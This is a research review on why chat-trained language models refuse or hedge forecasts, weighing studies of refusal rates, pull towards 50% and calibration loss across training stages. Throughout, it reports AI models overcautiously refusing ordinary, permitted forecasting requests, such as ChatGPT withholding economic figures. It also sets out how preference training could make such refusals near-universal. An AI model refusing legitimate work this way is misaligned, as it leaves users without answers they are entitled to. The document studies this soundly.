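*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used direct questions and varied the instructions around them. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B 100 questions due to resolve in December 2024, using 38 different prompts. The control prompt asked only for an estimate between 0% and 100% in the form "Forecast: X%". Each of the others added one idea, such as an instruction to start from a base rate or imagine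 a debate, or a statement that the forecast mattered to the user's career. The researchers did not ask again when a model refused, so their refusal counts are more complete than those of the twelve-model study from 2023.

Of 15,200 requests, 419 produced no forecast. The refusal rate ranged from 0.76% for Llama to 4.32% for GPT-4o. But 38% of the refusals came from a single prompt, which told the model to reply "No forecast given" if it thought it could not forecast the question for any reason. That works out to about 160 refusals in 400 requests, or 40%, compared with under 2% for the other 37 prompts combined.

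Adding one sentence permitting refusal thus multiplied the refusals more than twentyfold. These models readily declined to forecast when the prompt offered that option but rarely did so otherwise, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 had declined without being offered it. The contrast is suggestive, but the control prompt specified a form of answer with a blank for the number, which left little room for a refusal. Schoenegger and colleagues did not test how the same models would answer a casual question with no such form.

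Some of the prompts made the forecasts less hedged. With the control prompt, forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points from 50%. One variant promised a tip that ranged from $100 for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100% down to nothing for a forecast of 50%, and the average distance rose to 16.0. A prompt that asked for explicit Bayesian reasoning, in which the model starts from a prior probability and updates it with each piece of information, raised the distance to 19.9. The tip made no reliable difference to accuracy, and the Bayesian prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.03. If the models had sharper and better estimates that they weren't reporting, these prompts should have improved their scores.

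This evidence is limited because some of the questions were close to coin tosses, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later, and 50% is a good answer to those. A promised tip may also be too weak an incentive to overcome a strong habit from training.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts against the same control and added two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the longer prompts reliably improved accuracy, including one that required a probability in every case, with the base rate as a fallback. Each model received 1,900 requests, covering 100 questions with each of the 19 prompts. GPT-4o and Llama answered all but seven of theirs, while o1-mini left 226 unanswered, almost 12%. The researchers attributed most of the missing answers to refusals. Reluctance still varied greatly between models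 given the same prompts.

### Why wording cannot locate the cause

The Best Actor trials remain the clearest case in which rewording a question got an answer that ChatGPT usually withheld. They don't show where the reluctance came from, however, because asking for a story should have this effect under every proposed origin. Pretraining text includes columnists who say it is too early to tell and novelists who write what happens next. Supervised examples may pair a request for a prediction with a refusal, but a request for a scene resembles the creative-writing examples, which are answered with a finished scene. In preference training, raters who like caution in a forecast have no reason to like it in a play, so a reward model trained on their preferences would score the two differently. Safety tuning aimed at financial advice, or a system message that discouraged speculation, might not affect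 what a model writes for a fictional central banker.

The success of a narrative prompt therefore doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. Telling them apart requires giving the same prompt to the model at successive stages of training.

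## Forecasts that stay near the middle of the scale

Even when a prompt got a chat model to give a number, the number could be too cautious. Researchers in two early forecasting studies suspected that training had made their models' forecasts too cautious, through RLHF in one study and safety training in the other. Neither group compared a model at different stages of its training, but both published enough detail about the forecasts to check for a pull towards 50%.

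### GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament with 843 human participants. They used the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon.

Schoenegger and Park entered each question in its own chat on GPT-4's website, with the background text and resolution rules from Metaculus. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that it was a superforecaster and asked it to consider base rates, similar past events and reasons for and against its estimate. They did this partly to get GPT-4 "comfortably providing numerical predictions", and the superforecaster role achieved that consistently. When GPT-4 gave a range, they used the midpoint. They compared its one forecast per question with the median human forecast at the end of the same day.

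| | GPT-4 | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on the correct side of 50% | 16 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Average Brier score | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Spread relative to the average forecast | 48% | 74% |
| Spread relative to the midpoint of the scale | 42% | 58% |

GPT-4's score of 0.20 was not significantly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% (p = .23, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 23% of the time). Schoenegger and Park suggested that RLHF might pull GPT-4's forecasts towards 50%, "in a form of model conservatism".

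The last two rows of the table fit that idea, since GPT-4's forecasts were less spread out than the crowd's. But Schoenegger and Park found no significant difference in variance around the midpoint (p = .47) and concluded that their data did not support the hypothesis.

The gap between 48% and 74% overstates the difference in spread. Each figure is the standard deviation divided by the average forecast, so a lower average produces a higher figure. A standard deviation of 20 percentage points is 40% of an average of 50, but 67% of an average of 30. The published percentages are consistent with standard deviations of about 21 points for GPT-4 and 29 for the crowd, with average forecasts of about 44% and 39%.

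### What 23 questions can detect

A p-value of .47 from only 23 questions is weak evidence that GPT-4 did not hedge. With 23 forecasts in each group, the usual test for comparing two variances gives a significant result only if one standard deviation is at least about 1.5 times the other. The crowd's was about 1.4 times GPT-4's. If the true difference was that large, the test would detect it only about three times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 80 questions. These calculations are only a guide because they assume bell-shaped data, which forecasts rarely are.

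For some questions, the prompt also included the crowd's median forecast. This probably drew GPT-4's numbers towards the crowd's and could have hidden part of any difference between the two.

The crowd is a poor yardstick in any case. Its members could follow the news, whereas GPT-4 had only the background text, so GPT-4 had good reason to be less certain. It is more useful to ask whether GPT-4 would have scored better with bolder numbers. If a forecaster multiplies the distance of every forecast from 50% by $k$, the average Brier score becomes

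$$0.25-ak+bk^2$$

Here $b$ is the average squared distance of the original forecasts from 50%, and $a$ is larger the more those forecasts leaned towards what happened. GPT-4's average and standard deviation give $b\approx0.048$. Its score of 0.20 at $k=1$ then gives $a\approx0.098$. The score is lowest at $k=a/(2b)$, which is almost exactly 1.

So moving all of GPT-4's forecasts away from 50% would not have improved its score. With only 23 questions, the best $k$ could easily have been 0.6 or 1.4, so this calculation can't rule out moderate hedging. But it shows no sign of hedging, and on dynomight's much larger set of questions GPT-4 was overconfident.

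Schoenegger and Park had no version of GPT-4 without RLHF for comparison, so even a clear pull towards 50% would not have shown that RLHF was responsible. OpenAI reported that chat training worsened GPT-4's calibration, but a badly calibrated model's forecasts can be too extreme as well as too close to 50%.

Research on wording gives some reason to doubt the RLHF hypothesis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of confidence 0.82, and statements with words of doubt −1.86. Human raters also tended to reject answers that contained words of doubt. It would be a little surprising if RLHF discouraged "maybe" but encouraged 50%. This is possible, though, because raters who dislike vague wording may still like cautious numbers.

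### A system that rarely gave low probabilities

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of hedging. It first tested 14 chat models without giving them any news. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a Brier score of 0.208, while most of the others scored around 0.25 or worse. The human crowd scored 0.149.

Some of the models refused to answer, which Halawi and colleagues thought might be due to safety training. Because of these refusals, they added an instruction to their short prompt that was almost the same as dynomight's "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" instruction. For a longer prompt that asked for reasoning, they tried four versions on 200 questions. The versions were about equally accurate, so they chose the one with the fewest refusals, which averaged 88, against 93 to 106 for the others. If those are averages per model,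 the models refused more than 40% of the questions even with the best version.

They then built a forecasting system around GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 Turbo writes search queries, and the system collects news articles published before the date of the forecast.
2. GPT-3.5 rates the articles for relevance and summarises the useful ones in up to 100 words each.
3. GPT-4 Turbo reads the 15 most relevant summaries and makes three forecasts, each with a different reasoning prompt. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4 makes three more.
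4. The system combines the six forecasts into one.

To fine-tune GPT-4, Halawi and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 produce 73,632 forecasts, with reasoning, on questions that had already resolved. They kept only forecasts that had a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast and were within 15 percentage points of it. They then averaged each one with the crowd's forecast and used the average as the training target. The limit and the averaging were meant to prevent overconfidence. Of the 13,253 examples that remained, they used the 6,000 most recent.

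The system scored 0.179 on 914 test questions, behind the crowd's 0.149 but much closer to it than GPT-4 Turbo had come without news. Halawi and colleagues looked for the system's weaknesses on a validation set of 840 earlier questions. On these, it rarely gave low probabilities, and it did worse than the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain. They hypothesised that the model hedged because of its safety training. The system also improved more slowly than the crowd as a question's resolution date approached, and they suggested hedging as a reason for that too.

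As support, they report that when the crowd's forecast was within five points of 0% or 100%, the system was 7% more accurate, yet its Brier score was 0.04 worse. Accuracy here depends only on whether a forecast is on the correct side of 50%. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 3% chance, the system gives it 20%, and it does not happen. Both forecasts are on the correct side, but the crowd's Brier score is $0.03^2=0.0009$ and the system's is $0.20^2=0.04$. A series of forecasts like these would produce a gap of about 0.04 even though every forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

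The 7% is harder to understand. A well-calibrated crowd that forecasts within five points of 0% or 100% is on the correct side at least 95% of the time, so no system can be 7% more accurate. Either the crowd was wrong on these questions more often than its forecasts implied, or the 7% is a comparison with something other than the crowd.

Some of the patterns in the validation set may also have been partly luck. On validation questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246, a large advantage for the system, since lower scores are better. On the test set, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.238 and 0.240.

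### The McCarthy forecast

Halawi and colleagues illustrate the hedging with the fine-tuned GPT-4's response to the question of whether Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker, would resign from the US House of Representatives by 30 November 2023. The system had supplied the model with articles published that day, which reported that he had made no official announcement. The crowd's forecast had fallen to 1%, while GPT-4's was 20%.

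GPT-4 listed two strong reasons why McCarthy would not resign in time and called the probability low. It then added that the probability "should not be excessively confident in either direction" and gave a forecast of 0.20. McCarthy did not resign by the deadline.

The sentence about confidence likely came from the fine-tuning examples rather than safety training, even though it looks like hedging. Halawi and colleagues generated some of those examples with their best reasoning prompt, which included an instruction to check whether the initial probability was "excessively confident or not confident enough". GPT-4 could have learned to repeat this check along with the rest of the format, even though its own prompt no longer included the instruction.

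GPT-4's reasoning also doesn't mention that the deadline was that same day. It discusses McCarthy's fundraising, his family and the possibility of his deciding later. A forecaster who overlooked the date might sincerely think 20% was about right.

The fine-tuned GPT-4 could also give much more extreme forecasts than the crowd. Just before the films *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* opened, it gave a 95% chance that *Barbie* would earn at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on the opening weekend, because it had confused projections with results. The crowd gave a 73% chance, and *Barbie* ended up earning less than twice as much.

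### Other explanations for the missing low numbers

The method of choosing fine-tuning examples probably left out most forecasts that were rightly close to zero. If the crowd gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, only a forecast below 1% can beat the crowd, and chat models seldom give such precise numbers. If the event does happen, every forecast above 1% and up to 16% qualifies. GPT-4 would therefore have been trained on few examples in which a near-certain forecast was right.

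Averaging with the crowd also made the targets less extreme. If the crowd said 8% and a model's forecast of 2% proved better, GPT-4 learned to forecast 5%. Training choices like these can greatly change how often a model gives forecasts near 0% or 100%. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), 39.3% of a model's forecasts were within ten points of either end after one form of training, and 13.1% were after another with more safeguards and data.

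Halawi and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4 Turbo, so fine-tuning can't explain caution in its three forecasts. Combining the six forecasts also moves low numbers towards the middle of the scale. If the forecasts are 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.40, the median is 0.05 and the mean is 0.14. Halawi and colleagues used a "trimmed mean", which halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and divides the rest of that weight among the other five. In this example it gives 0.11, more than twice 0.05, although four of the six forecasts are 0.05 or lower.

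Averaging forecasts can give too cautious a result even when each forecast is well calibrated. If two forecasters each have a different piece of evidence against an event, the combined evidence supports a lower probability than either gave alone, but their average lies between the two.

Averaging may not have mattered much. When Halawi and colleagues tried several ways of combining forecasts, the trimmed mean scored 0.1649 and the median 0.1651 on the validation set. If averaging had made the forecasts much worse, the median should have done better. Averaging might still have mattered on the questions where the crowd was nearly certain, since those were only part of the set. It played no part in the McCarthy forecast, which was a single response.

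The system may also have known less than the crowd. A base rate of 20% can be its best estimate even if better-informed people have good reason to say 3%. Calibration helps to distinguish this lack of information from hedging, because if the forecaster is hedging, fewer than 20% of the events given a 20% chance will happen.

By this test, the system hedged somewhat. Halawi and colleagues found that most of its calibration error came from underconfidence. Events it rated near zero happened less often than predicted, and events it rated near one happened more often. But the system was well calibrated overall, and standard calibration corrections did not improve its performance. The hedging was probably real but small, and it could have come from the prompts, the fine-tuning or the averaging as easily as from OpenAI's safety training.

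### Low forecasts from PaLM 2

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* found that Google's PaLM 2 did not show the same pull towards 50%, which might be expected in other companies' models if chat training generally caused it. The researchers used questions from an internal prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees trade a virtual currency. PaLM 2's training text ended in July 2022, so they asked it for forecasts as of 1 August 2022 on 78 events still undecided then.

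| | Prediction market | PaLM 2, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 33% | 25% |
| Brier score, all events | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Brier score, events that happened | 0.259 | 0.341 |
| Brier score, events that did not happen | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| Average of the last two scores | 0.175 | 0.196 |

PaLM 2 beat the market over all events, but it did so by giving low probabilities when most of the answers were no. The researchers therefore introduced a "weighted" Brier score, which gives equal weight to events that happened and events that did not, and the market did better on that measure.

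The scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened, so PaLM 2's average forecast of 25% was close to the true frequency and doesn't by itself show a bias. A bias towards low numbers was clearer when the researchers reversed the questions, asking for instance for the probability that a candidate would not become president. PaLM 2's average answer was then about 60%, and the averages for an event and its opposite added up to only 86%. A simple pull towards 50% would have raised low forecasts and lowered high ones by similar amounts, leaving the total at about 100%.

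PaLM 2's forecasts were consistently higher when it had to write a rationale first. This may be another reason why Halawi and colleagues' system produced too few low probabilities, since its prompts asked for arguments on both sides before a number. However, that system used GPT-4, which may not react in the same way.

The paper describes PaLM 2 only as a pretrained model and does not specify what further training, if any, this version received, so it can't show how chat training affects forecasts.

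### FutureSearch's audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Some people still suspect in 2026 that training makes models too cautious. FutureSearch builds forecasting agents, which are models that search for and read web pages before answering. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had resolved by the end of that year. The agents could search only a stored collection of web pages, so they could not see later news. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models they compared, with a Brier score of 0.131.

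Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of Opus's forecasts. About half had the worst scores, and the rest had done worst compared with FutureSearch's more accurate forecasting system. The experts judged most of the 130 to be high quality and found significant reasoning errors in 24. In one kind of error, Opus reached a very good forecast and then fell back on a more conservative starting estimate.

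Schwarz (2026) described four cases in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*. In the most striking, Opus had to forecast whether the New York mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. It found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which comes to 1.34 million. Opus then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

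| Question | Opus 4.6's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.3 million ballots in New York? | 25% | Yes |
| A UN Security Council ceasefire resolution without a US veto? | 8% | Yes |
| A fall of at least 8% in the Argentine peso? | 85% | No |
| Confirmed direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments? | 10% | Yes |

Schwarz suggested that pressure against overconfidence during RLHF could lead models to avoid stating well-supported conclusions. He also wondered whether the behaviour might be an intended safety feature. He did not test either idea.

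None of these forecasts is near the middle of the scale. An estimate of 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold and rests on a ratio that varies between elections, so it justifies a probability somewhat above 50%. Opus answered 25%, which is on the other side of 50% and further from it, so its mistake was different from hedging. The Security Council and Venezuela forecasts were also confident. Schwarz compares the pattern to the forecasting adage "things don't happen", although in the peso case Opus was too confident that something would happen.

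The audit can't show how common such mistakes are. The experts looked at fewer than one in ten of Opus's forecasts, and FutureSearch had chosen those because they turned out badly. If Opus rightly distrusted some calculations, its caution would have improved those forecasts, and they would probably not have been among the 130. Schwarz calls his examples "rare" in his title.

Across the full set, Opus does not seem to have hedged much. Liptay and colleagues measured calibration as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, which was 0.005 for Opus. Eliminating that gap would have reduced its Brier score from 0.131 to about 0.126. Opus may still have been too cautious on some questions and too bold on others, since opposite errors can cancel out in this measure.

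Of the four models, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best calibration (0.003) but the worst Brier score (0.165). Liptay and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who always gives London's average chance of rain without checking the radar. Such forecasts are all close together, but the forecaster isn't withholding any information.

The most direct way to check for hedging is to move a model's forecasts away from 50% and see whether they improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) repeats the claim that language models "tend to hedge towards 0.5" and tests a correction that multiplies the log odds by $\sqrt{3}$, which turns a forecast of 20% into about 8%. The correction made the Brier score slightly worse, raising it from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The original forecasts may still have been too cautious, but not by enough for a correction of that size to help.

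## Comparisons of models before and after chat training

The best-known comparison of a model before and after chat training is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI gave the base model and the finished chat model the same questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and compared each model's confidence with how often it was right. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, and the chat model was noticeably less so.

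For every question, OpenAI took the probability that the model assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D as its next token. OpenAI sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie along the diagonal.

A single number, the expected calibration error, summarises how far the points are from that line:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

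Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share that were correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average probability. GPT-4's error was 0.007 before post-training (the training after pretraining) and 0.074 afterwards. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to about seven.

The base model and the chat model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, which suggests that post-training had not removed GPT-4's knowledge.

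In a discussion of dynomight's post, the commenter gwern linked the lost calibration to cautious forecasting. GPT-4's forecasts in Schoenegger and Park's tournament clustered around 60%, which gwern thought looked "tuned to be mealy-mouthed". The calibration plots only weakly support that interpretation, because they cover exam questions with settled answers and show the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to four answer letters, not numbers it wrote in a reply. Measuring those probabilities also gave GPT-4 no opportunity to refuse.

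Poor calibration is different from reluctance to answer. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing. A model that assigns "Yes" a probability of 10% but writes that it cannot predict the future is calibrated but reluctant. A model that assigns "Yes" a probability of 1% and writes "1%" is miscalibrated but not reluctant.

### Too confident, not too cautious

The size of a calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence of the direction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. At Anthropic, they tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models were well calibrated on many sets of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters.

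In a quick additional experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested chat models that Anthropic had made from these base models with RLHF. Calibration looked very poor at first, but it mostly recovered when they raised the "temperature" to 2.5, which divides the logarithm of the odds between any two options by 2.5. With two options, a probability of 95% becomes about 76%, and 99% becomes about 86%. The same temperature worked on three sets of questions.

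Making probabilities less extreme helps only if they were too extreme, so RLHF had made these models overconfident, which is the opposite of hedging. RLHF had also left much of the underlying information intact, since the correction never changes which option the model ranks highest.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on medical licensing questions. When GPT-3.5 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, the answer was right only 55% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4. Because the two models are from different generations, the comparison doesn't show which training stage caused the overconfidence, but it does show that calibration could vary widely between models from the same company.

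### Confidence that a chat model states in words

The probability a chat model states for an answer can differ from the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the two in five chat models on trivia, school science and questions designed to attract common misconceptions. They couldn't read token probabilities in most of these models, so they asked each question ten times and instead used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. Separately, they asked the models for an answer and the probability that it was right.

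The table gives the expected calibration error of the sampled confidence, followed by that of the stated confidence. Lower is better.

| Chat model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science (SciQ) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
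| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

Stated confidence was better in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four possible answers with a probability for each often helped much more, and reduced GPT-3.5's error on the science questions to 0.065.

Some of the improvement could have come from a general shift towards moderate numbers. If a model's sampled confidence is too high, almost any shift towards the middle will improve its calibration, even if the model cannot tell which of its answers are doubtful. But on trivia, GPT-4's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as its sampled confidence did (0.937 against 0.950, where 1 is best), so it was not just repeating a moderate number.

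Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in June 2023, around the time ChatGPT was refusing all of Pham and Cunningham's direct requests for economic figures. Chat training evidently hadn't made the model unwilling to give probabilities altogether. The comparison is imperfect because Tian and colleagues specified the response format in their prompt and asked how likely an existing answer was to be right, not how likely an event was to happen.

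They also had no base versions to compare the stated numbers with. They could compare Llama 2 70B's token probabilities before and after RLHF, which generally made them less well calibrated.

### The case for pretraining

Another possibility is that base models were already bad at giving forecasts. People who write about the future usually say that something is likely, or could happen, without giving a number. Training on their writing would give a model few examples of questions followed by "12%" and many followed by paragraphs of discussion. When people do give a number, it is often a round one like "fifty-fifty". A base model might therefore write non-committal answers and hedged numbers before anyone trained it to be cautious.

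Kadavath and colleagues had base models answer a question and then judge their own answer by choosing between "(A) True" and "(B) False". Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated.

So a model can put its probabilities near 50% without any chat training. This may simply be because the format is unfamiliar, in which case the model may split its probability between the two letters until a few examples make the task clear. The questions were also about facts, so we can't infer from the result how the same models would have forecast next year's elections.

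Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and their largest model chose it too rarely, even after seeing five examples. This is only weak evidence that base models did not favour noncommittal answers, since "none of the above" is a definite claim that all the other options are wrong.

### Does a model take the future for fiction?

A second argument that the reluctance arose in pretraining concerns dates. If a model's training text was collected in 2021, any article in it dated 2030 is fiction, a joke or speculation. A model asked to continue such an article may therefore write fiction too, instead of estimating what 2030 will be like.

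Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues wanted to use language models to predict future research. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), they considered whether a model would treat a future-dated document as a real text from that year or as something written in the present. Their best guess was that models at the time mostly did the second, and they "weakly" believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

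Their evidence was preliminary. GPT-3.5 tended to write from a present-day standpoint, for instance by using "today" to mean the actual present in a document that was supposed to come from a later year. They also asked text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often classified an article as inauthentic when the date was after 2022, although it had classified the same article as authentic with an earlier date.

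However, the model did not seem to judge very carefully whether an article fitted its date. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections in years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues had planned to include an example of a future date improving GPT-3.5's output, but removed it when further checks left them unsure that the effect was real.

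Even if they were right, it isn't clear that this would explain the reluctance. The models they tested had been fine-tuned, so the habit need not have come from pretraining. More importantly, a model that treats the prompt as fiction should continue the story, not refuse. Pretraining text also contains plenty of questions like "Will this bill pass by June?", which people ask before the event, so such a question is not a text from the future.

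The fiction hypothesis could explain why ChatGPT's inflation figures in response to the narrative prompts depended on who was speaking, but it does little to explain why the direct prompts produced no figures.

### How a base model can avoid the question

The main objection to the pretraining argument is that a base model hasn't learned to act as an assistant, so it hasn't picked up an assistant's habit of declining requests. Sempere got numbers from GPT-3, though possibly not from a base version.

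A text can fail to answer a question without containing a refusal. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend). The model wrote that there was no single solution, then described the first steps towards one. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution.

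The first response looks like a chat model being cautious, but it is also what an article with that title would probably contain. Text-davinci-003 had been through RLHF, so this example doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Hubinger and colleagues also tried davinci, the base version of GPT-3. Its output was often repetitive, but it too seemed to continue the title as if a real solution were unlikely to follow.

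Pretraining is therefore a plausible source of non-committal answers, and perhaps of some hedged numbers. But if a chat model was more reluctant than its base model, pretraining alone can't explain the difference.

### Following one model through its training

OpenAI's two plots show only the beginning and end of the process. Some developers now release the model after every stage, which allows a finer comparison. A typical sequence is the base model, supervised fine-tuning, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, for example against the known solution to a maths problem.

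Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, through these four stages. They asked each version 22,267 trivia questions and looked for answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. (The average was a geometric mean, which a single improbable token can lower considerably.)

| Stage | Near-certain answers | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
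|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that near-certain errors became almost 14 times as common. But near-certain correct answers also became much more common, so the chance that a near-certain answer was wrong roughly tripled. This is still a clear loss of calibration. Every stage contributed to it, and none made the model more hesitant.

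The exact counts are uncertain because different tables in the paper give 23, 38 and 63 near-certain errors for the same Llama 3.1 base model. All three are far below the 596 or more that the paper reports for Meta's own chat version, so the direction of the change is clear.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the chat format was responsible. They tested three other chat models with their usual format and with a bare prompt like those given to base models.

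| Model | Errors: base | Errors: chat model, bare prompt | Errors: chat model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changes to the model itself explain most of the increase, but their figures support this only for Mistral, and barely. With the bare prompt, Mistral kept 51% of the increase over its base version, Qwen 34% and Llama 15%. Most of Llama's extra overconfidence appeared only when the prompt looked like a conversation. A habit of refusing forecasts could depend on the chat format in the same way, and a researcher who used only bare prompts might miss it.

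In another of their results, from a different line of models based on Mistral, supervised fine-tuning reduced the number of near-certain errors, counted at a threshold of 95%, from 186 to 13. The measurement made the model look less confident than it was, because the model had started to answer in full sentences, and ordinary words with several possible alternatives lowered the average probability. At a threshold of 80%, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

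### Why preference training sharpens probabilities

Two other studies attribute most of the loss of calibration to preference training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a Mistral base model and its supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data, starting from a Qwen chat model. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning worsened calibration.

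*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the difference to what each method rewards. Suppose that, given everything a model knows, "Yes" has a 70% chance of being the right answer. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. The average penalty is lowest if it gives "Yes" exactly 70%. But if the model receives one point for each correct answer and says "Yes" with probability $p$, its average reward is

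$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

which is highest at $p=1$. The model does best by always saying "Yes".

The same effect could turn a mild preference for caution into a strong habit. For the RLHF objective given earlier in this report's account of training, the best possible model satisfies

$$\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the supervised model declines to forecast in 5% of its replies and gives a probability in the rest. If the reward model scores declining 0.5 points higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of declining rise by a factor of $e^5\approx148$, and refusals rise from 5% to about 89% of replies. If the reward model instead scores giving a probability 0.5 points higher, refusals almost disappear.

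A chat model can therefore be overconfident about trivia and still refuse nearly every forecast. Preference training can concentrate a model's replies on whatever scores best, and for forecasts that may be "I cannot predict the future." This is only a possible mechanism. Training may not reach the optimum, and ChatGPT's mixture of names and non-answers about the Oscars suggests that it hadn't settled on one kind of reply to those questions.

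The content of the preference data also matters. For trivia and maths questions, *Know When You're Wrong* used the right answer as the preferred response and an empty reply as the rejected one. This training favours answering over silence, so it is unlikely to produce a reluctant model. Data in which people preferred careful answers could make a model more reluctant.

Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including two sizes of LLaVA, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some question sets but improved on more.

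### The missing experiment

These studies measure models' confidence on questions whose answers are already known, mostly trivia, exam questions and questions about images. None reports whether a model became less willing to forecast future events from one training stage to the next. A direct test would ask every checkpoint (a saved version of the model) the same forecasting questions with set dates, and score refusals, non-committal answers and hedged numbers separately.

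Models suitable for this comparison are available. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares the training stages of a fully open model at four sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, though it uses general benchmarks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the stages of the later OLMo 3 and of Tülu 3, using 263 prompts to study how similar models' answers are.

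The questions should concern events after the knowledge cutoff whose outcomes are now known, and should cover both sensitive subjects, such as share prices, and harmless ones, such as snow. It would also help to include past events that are just as uncertain to the model, such as a small town council's vote ten years ago. If a model gives a probability for that vote but refuses to give one for a vote next June, uncertainty alone can't explain the refusal.

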